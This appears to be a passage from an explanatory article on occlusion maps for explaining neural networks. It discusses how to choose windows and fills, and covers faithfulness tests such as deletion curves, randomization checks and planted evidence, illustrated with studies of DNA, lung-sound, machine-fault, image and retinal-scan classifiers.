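Proteins that control genes usually recognise a motif, a short pattern of bases, and a sequence may contain more than one copy. *Global importance analysis* studies a network that predicts how strongly the protein RBFOX1 binds to RNA, a close relative of DNA in which U replaces T. The protein's motif is UGCAUG. A sequence with a single intact copy got a high score, but so did one with several imperfect copies. When there are several copies, a single mutation can have little effect on the score because the other copies remain in place. *Deep Learning for Elucidating Modifications to RNA*, a review, describes such redundant sites as a continuing difficulty for the method.

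*Global importance analysis* proposes inserting a motif into many random sequences, rather than hiding it, and measuring the average change in the prediction. This shows what the motif adds when no other copy was deliberately included.

Another remedy is to hide a wider window, which again requires choosing a fill. *Dissection of core promoter syntax through single nucleotide resolution modeling* replaces ten bases at a time with shuffled DNA that keeps the frequencies of neighbouring pairs, and averages the results of five shuffles. *Helixer*, a program that finds genes, replaces known motifs with the letter N, which stands for an unknown base. The network receives N as 0.25 of each base, much like a grey patch in an image. Genome files use N wherever the base is uncertain, so a network's training data may well include it.

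*MEDNA-DFM* (2026) replaces whole motifs to explain a network that predicts methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. It changes GAGG to CTCC and AAAA to TATA. This preserves the total of G and C and the total of A and T, but it changes the frequencies of individual bases on the strand that contains the motif, where three Gs become three Cs. The paper wrongly states that the frequencies are strictly preserved. As a control, it reports that the network's accuracy on sequences without the mark stayed at exactly 0.9299, but this couldn't have changed because the researchers hadn't altered those sequences. Mutating the same number of bases outside the motifs would have been a real control.

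### Matching the unit and the fill

In all these inputs, the window works best when it matches a unit in the data, such as a cycle, a moving object or a word. The smallest unit isn't always the best choice. In DNA that unit is a single base, but a network may respond to whole motifs, so it can help to scan with windows of both sizes.

The fill should be something that appeared in the model's training data, such as a real DNA base. An unknown-word marker may not have. The fill also shouldn't suggest a particular class. Flat voltages appeared often in the power network's training data, but as interruptions, and the review classifier associated "warm" with praise. The safest fill is one that occurs in ordinary inputs of every class, such as a healthy cycle of voltage. Where no single value is neutral, as with words, the user can average over several and check how much the results differ.

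## How can an occlusion map be checked?

An occlusion map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses. A sensible window and fill make this more likely but don't guarantee it, and an unfaithful map can still look plausible. Researchers therefore test maps by hiding regions in the order of their scores, comparing the map with an annotated region, repeating the scan on a model with random weights, or planting evidence at a known place. None of these tests is conclusive, because an unfaithful map can pass any of them and a faithful one can fail some.

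### Deletion and insertion

The deletion test hides the regions one at a time, from highest score to lowest, until nothing is visible. It then averages the class probability over all the steps (the area under the deletion curve), and a lower average is better. The insertion test starts from a blurred or fully hidden input and reveals the regions in the same order, so a higher average is better.

Suppose an image has four regions, which the map ranks A, B, C, D.

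| Number of regions hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first (A, B, C, D) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Lowest score first (D, C, B, A) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The 0.34 means little without the average for a random order to compare it with, because a network that fails whenever anything is missing gives a low average for any order.

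The test ignores the size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the curve unchanged, so a good result doesn't show that a score of 0.3 is accurate. (The sensitivity-n test described earlier does check the sizes.)

The first step of the test cannot check an occlusion map made with the same regions, output and fill. It repeats a measurement already in the map, and no other ranking can produce a larger first drop. Later steps are more informative because several regions are hidden together, which can expose duplicated evidence. For example, an image might have ten regions, two of which each contain a dog, with either dog alone enough to keep the output unchanged. A ranking that puts both dogs first removes the evidence in two steps. The occlusion map scores both dogs zero, so it gives no reason to hide them early, and a random order takes 7.3 steps on average to hide both.

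Missingness bias can also lower the probability in the later steps, when much of the image is hidden. Sarpong and Commey describe a compute-intensive remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher hides the top-ranked parts of every training image, trains a new model on those images, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained on randomly masked images. But if the remaining parts duplicate the hidden evidence, the new model can learn to use them instead, and the map will look wrong even if it correctly showed what the original model used.

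Akbasli and Serin (2026), in *Patient-level validation of a foundation-model pipeline for pediatric lung sounds*, test their occlusion maps in several ways, which is unusual in applied work. They explain two classifiers of children's breathing sounds, one that separates normal from abnormal sounds and one that separates normal sounds, crackles and wheezes. Each input is a two-second clip, converted to a mel spectrogram and divided into 96 patches (12 time steps by 8 frequency bands). They replace one patch at a time with the clip's median value and record how much the probability of the true class falls. They chose the test sounds by a fixed rule.

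Hiding the patches in order of score gave an average probability of 0.605 for the two-class model, compared with 0.719 for a random order. For the three-class model, the averages were 0.507 and 0.688. The maps therefore contain information about which patches affect the models, although this test favors occlusion maps.

### Does the score fall in the right place?

If someone has marked the object in a picture or the event in a recording, the user can compare the map with the marked region. The pointing game checks only whether the map's highest-scoring point lies inside that region. Overlap measures compare the shape of the map's top-scoring part with the shape of the region. Bansal and colleagues used a similar measure, localization error, to compare window sizes.

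These tests assume that the model uses what the annotator marked, so a faithful map would fail them if the classifier relied on the lawn instead of the marked object. Sarpong and Commey add that a map can match the annotation perfectly and still be unfaithful.

A localization score also has to be compared with chance. For the lung sounds, 80% of the two-class model's positive score fell inside the event that physicians had marked, but the events filled 70% of the clip on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would reach 70%. For the three-class model, 67% of the score fell inside events that filled 63% of the clip. These results are only 1.14 and 1.06 times chance, so Akbasli and Serin don't use the maps to locate abnormal sounds.

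The score outside the events may not be a mistake. The researchers had cut each event out of its recording and filled the rest of the two seconds with faint noise, so the amount of padding reveals how long the event was. Length alone separated normal from abnormal sounds with an AUROC of 0.78 (0.5 is guessing), so a network could do better by using the padding. A new network trained on clips with real surrounding sound scored 0.961, against 0.967 for the original. This shows that a network doesn't need the padding to perform well, but the original may still have used it.

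### Scores in nearly empty bands

The clearest warning sign in the lung-sound maps was which frequencies they highlighted. A filter had removed most of the energy outside 100 to 1,800 Hz before the sound reached the network. Yet for normal sounds, 67.9% of the two-class model's positive score lay above about 1,780 Hz, where only faint sound remained, compared with 20.0% for abnormal sounds.

The paper's band edges suggest that four of the eight bands lie above the cut-off, so a uniform map would put about half its score there. The 67.9% is less extreme by that standard, but still strange for bands with so little sound.

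Akbasli and Serin conclude that the models use these bands when they are available. The spectrogram's gain adjustment may have made the residue detectable by the network. The fill could also explain the result. If the clip's median is louder than the residue, hiding a patch adds sound to near-silence, which could make a normal breath look abnormal. Repeating the scan with each band's own median as the fill would help distinguish the two explanations.

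The researchers trained another network with those bands replaced by the median, and its AUROC was 0.969, so the bands aren't necessary for the task. A deletion test couldn't have shown that anything was odd, because hiding these patches does lower the probability. Someone had to know about the filter to notice the problem.

### Comparison with a randomized model

The model-randomization test replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers. If the map barely changes, it can't be describing anything the model learned. A related test trains the model on shuffled labels. Sarpong and Commey report that plain gradient maps pass the model-randomization test and that two methods fail it. One of the two is the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus had tried to validate with their grey squares.

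Occlusion is unlikely to fail so badly, since it uses only the model's outputs. But a black square on a bright patch changes the input a lot, and may change a random network's output too. Any similarity between the trained and random networks' maps therefore gives a rough idea of how much of the pattern comes from the input and the fill.

For the lung-sound models, Akbasli and Serin randomized only the final classification layers and kept the trained encoder, which is a milder test than randomizing everything. The median rank correlation between the original and randomized maps was 0.19 for the two-class model and 0.03 for the three-class model. Low values are good here, but a mix of strong positive and negative correlations can also produce a median near zero, so it helps to look at the individual values.

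They also compared the occlusion maps with maps from integrated gradients. The median correlations were only 0.09 and 0.13, although high values would be desirable here. The two-class model's occlusion maps were thus more similar to those of a partly random model than to the integrated gradients maps of the same model. The researchers advise caution in reading any individual map.

The two methods measure different things, so low agreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking, before treating a disagreement as a finding, that both methods explain the same output, use the same regions and baseline, and have small enough approximation errors.

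Passing the randomization test is only weak evidence that an occlusion map is accurate. A map that mostly reflects the trained model's response to the grey squares themselves would pass, because a randomized model responds to them differently.

### Planted evidence

The most convincing test gives the model evidence at a place the researcher has chosen. In the version Sarpong and Commey describe for text classification, researchers add words that give away the label to the training data, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether the explanation ranks them near the top. This test is stronger than an ordinary localization test because the researchers have confirmed that the model uses the planted words.

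The same test could be used for sound. One could add a faint 3,000 Hz tone to every training clip of rain, train a classifier, and confirm that it labels a clip of traffic "rain" when the tone is added. An occlusion map of that clip should then peak at the tone. If it doesn't, the window or the fill is unsuitable. This is a better way to choose settings than picking the map that looks best. The chosen settings may still not suit the original classifier, because the evidence it uses may be spread out or duplicated, unlike a single compact tone.

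Morais and colleagues plant sounds in the test clips but not in the training data. Their software builds ten-second scenes by placing isolated recordings, each at most three seconds long, over neutral background noise. It records when each sound starts and ends, so nobody has to annotate the clips. To judge an explanation, they divide the share of the score that falls on the relevant sound by the share of the clip that the sound fills. If a two-second bark gets half the score, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

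As with Mishra and colleagues' singing excerpts, knowing where a sound is doesn't prove that the model used it. Morais and colleagues partly address this problem with 3,000 altered scenes. Some alterations, such as a different background, leave the correct answer the same, while others add, remove or move a sound and may change the correct answer. If removing a bark changes the model's answer, the bark mattered in that scene.

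Such pairs of scenes could also solve the problem of the fill. When the software renders a scene without the bark, the background noise continues where the bark was, with no gap or edge. The change in the model's output is then almost entirely due to removing the bark, and the user could compare it with the occlusion map's score for the same stretch of time.

The evidence for some correct answers isn't confined to one part of the input. If the question is whether a clip contains a dog and the correct answer is no, the evidence is the whole clip. Morais and colleagues define no target region for such questions.

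### When the test resembles the method

*A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) compares four explanation methods on a network that detects machine faults from sound. The network is trained only on normal recordings and gives each new recording an anomaly score, which rises as the sound differs more from normal. The data cover 14 types of machine, including fans, gearboxes and toy trains, with 200 test recordings for each.

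The test has four steps:

1. Divide the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 Hz wide.
2. Average the explanation's scores within each band.
3. Set one band at a time to zero and record how much the anomaly score changes, ignoring the direction.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the averages from step 2 and the changes from step 3.

A correlation of 1 means the map puts the bands in the right order. The table also includes SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over several noisy copies of the input.

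| Method | Overall correlation | Lowest machine | Highest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 | 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 | 0.922 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 | 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.751 |

Occlusion scored highest on 9 of the 14 machines. The overall figures use a transformation that gives extra weight to correlations near 1. Plain averages would be 0.82 for occlusion, 0.49 for integrated gradients, 0.44 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SmoothGrad. Occlusion leads either way, but the order of the next two depends on how the correlations are averaged.

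Buck and colleagues warn that this result was partly to be expected, because the test and occlusion both remove part of the spectrogram and measure the change in output. If the occlusion window were as tall as a band and as long as the recording, and the fill were zero, each score in the map would equal the number the test compares it with, so the correlation would be perfect for any network.

The test is informative because the occlusion windows were patches smaller than a band. Hiding patches one at a time predicted fairly well which band would matter most when all its patches were hidden together, though it might not have if the evidence had been heavily duplicated. The gradient methods predicted the most important band much less reliably, which matters to an engineer who wants to know what would happen if a band were silent.

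However, the test can't detect errors it shares with the map. A network trained only on recordings of normal machines may well treat a silent band as a fault. If so, filling a band with zeros raises the anomaly score even when the network would otherwise ignore that band's content. The occlusion map gives the band a high score, and the test confirms it. Replacing the band with the same band from another normal recording would be a more independent test.

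The test is also coarse because it averages over the whole recording, so a map could have every score at the wrong moment and still get a correlation of 1.

The paper is inconsistent about which network it tests. Its overview describes retraining the network for each missing band, while the section that defines the change in anomaly score mentions only masking. The difference matters because a retrained network can perform better without a band that the original used. Removing everything above 6,400 Hz and retraining raised the mean AUROC from 73.5% to 76.8% on one group of machines, but lowered it from 72% to 69% on the other. If the original network relied on unhelpful noise above 6,400 Hz, a faithful map of that network should highlight the noise.

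### When the fill decides the winner

Deletion and insertion tests need a fill, just as occlusion does. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, who also developed PredDiff, measured how much the choice of fill matters. They ranked several gradient and backpropagation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, repeating the deletion test in 40 set-ups that combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet-50.

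The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the highest-scoring regions were removed first, and 23 when the lowest-scoring regions were removed first. The table shows four of the results. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, one layer at a time.

| Fill | Regions hidden first | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
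| Patches from training images | Highest score | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |
| Patches from training images | Lowest score | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Generated by a diffusion model | Highest score | LRP | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients |
| Generated by a diffusion model | Lowest score | Integrated gradients | LRP | Plain gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two set-ups and last in the other two. A researcher who wanted to promote a method could choose a set-up that favours it.

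Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the curve for a random order. Suppose a fill disrupts the network so much that hiding regions at random gives an average probability of 0.2. Even a perfect ranking can lower that average by at most 0.2 when the top regions are hidden first, so good and bad methods get similar scores. Hiding the bottom regions first can raise the average by up to 0.8, which makes differences between methods easier to see. With a fill that disrupts the network only slightly, the random average is high, so hiding the top regions first separates the methods better.

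They propose running the test in both directions and subtracting:

symmetric relevance gain = average with lowest scores first − average with highest scores first

For the four-region image, this gives 0.65 − 0.34 = 0.31. A random ranking scores zero on average, whatever the fill. With this measure, the 40 set-ups gave only 7 different rankings of the methods, and the disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across set-ups fell from at least 0.011 to 0.0005.

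Consistent rankings aren't necessarily correct, because every set-up hides parts of the picture, so they could all share a bias. The measure also still gives an advantage to explanations that use the same fill as the test. When the test used a simple inpainting algorithm, Shapley values scored 0.47 if computed with that algorithm and 0.40 if computed with the mean colour.

In the same comparison, hiding one region at a time with the matching fill scored 0.33, slightly less than LRP at 0.35. Shapley values beat both even with a mismatched fill, so matching the fill wasn't the only thing that mattered. Each image had only 25 large regions, and smaller windows might give a different result.

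The random-order curve is useful even when there is only one map to check, because it shows how quickly the model's probability falls as the chosen fill covers arbitrary regions. In Blücher and colleagues' experiments, the fill affected the curve more than the number of regions, their shape or the network did. The network still mattered, since one of the two ResNet-50s had been trained on heavily altered images and largely ignored patches of constant colour. A slow fall isn't always a good sign, because a generator used as the fill can keep the probability high by redrawing the object.

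### What to report beside a map

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution methods, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies it to occlusion maps.

| Item | What to state for an occlusion map |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The exact trained model, the input, the class, and whether the score is a logit or a probability |
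| Features and display | The size and shape of the window, and any absolute values, clipping, smoothing or colour scaling |
| Reference | The fill |
| Meaning of "absent" | Whether the fill is fixed or sampled, and whether it depends on the surroundings |
| Sampling design | The stride, the starting point and the treatment of edges |
| Mathematical properties | That the scores needn't add up to the fall in output when everything is hidden |
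| Approximation and randomness | The number of samples, the random seeds and the variation between runs |
| Randomization check | How the map changes with random weights or shuffled labels |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each, such as a deletion curve and the map's response to tiny changes in the input |
| Known failure modes | Those likely to apply, such as duplicated evidence or a fill unlike the training data |

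The list is long, but most items take only a few words. Sarpong and Commey give two worked examples, each no longer than a paragraph.

*Where to Predict in Retinal OCT?* (Feng, Lau and Thakoor, 2026) describes what happens when part of this record is missing. The researchers study networks that learn from cross-sectional scans of the retina. Their idea came partly from old occlusion maps of glaucoma classifiers, in which the retina itself seemed to matter. To make these maps, the researchers hid encoded features instead of pixels. They left one patch out of the average that represents a slice of the scan and recorded the change in the logit.

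The pictures of the maps survive, but the numbers they were drawn from and the full record of how the researchers scaled them don't. According to the old notes, the displays changed with the numerical precision and the colour scale. The examples weren't a fair sample, because they came from correctly classified eyes and from slices chosen as informative. Feng and colleagues therefore treat the maps only as the origin of their question and draw no conclusions from them about which regions the classifiers relied on.

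The sensitivity to precision makes sense if the old classifiers had the same layout as the networks in the main study, with 256 patches in a slice and 100 slices in a scan. Leaving out one patch would then change only a tiny part of the input to the final layers. A 16-bit number between 2 and 4 can change only in steps of about 0.002, so a smaller effect may vanish or turn into rounding noise. If the software then stretches each map to fill the colour scale, the noise looks as strong as a real effect. Readers could spot this if the largest drop were reported next to the map.

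To repeat the analysis, Feng and colleagues would need the original arrays, the identity of the trained models and the plotting steps. A checklist in a paper can't replace the arrays, but the arrays are small enough to publish with the paper.
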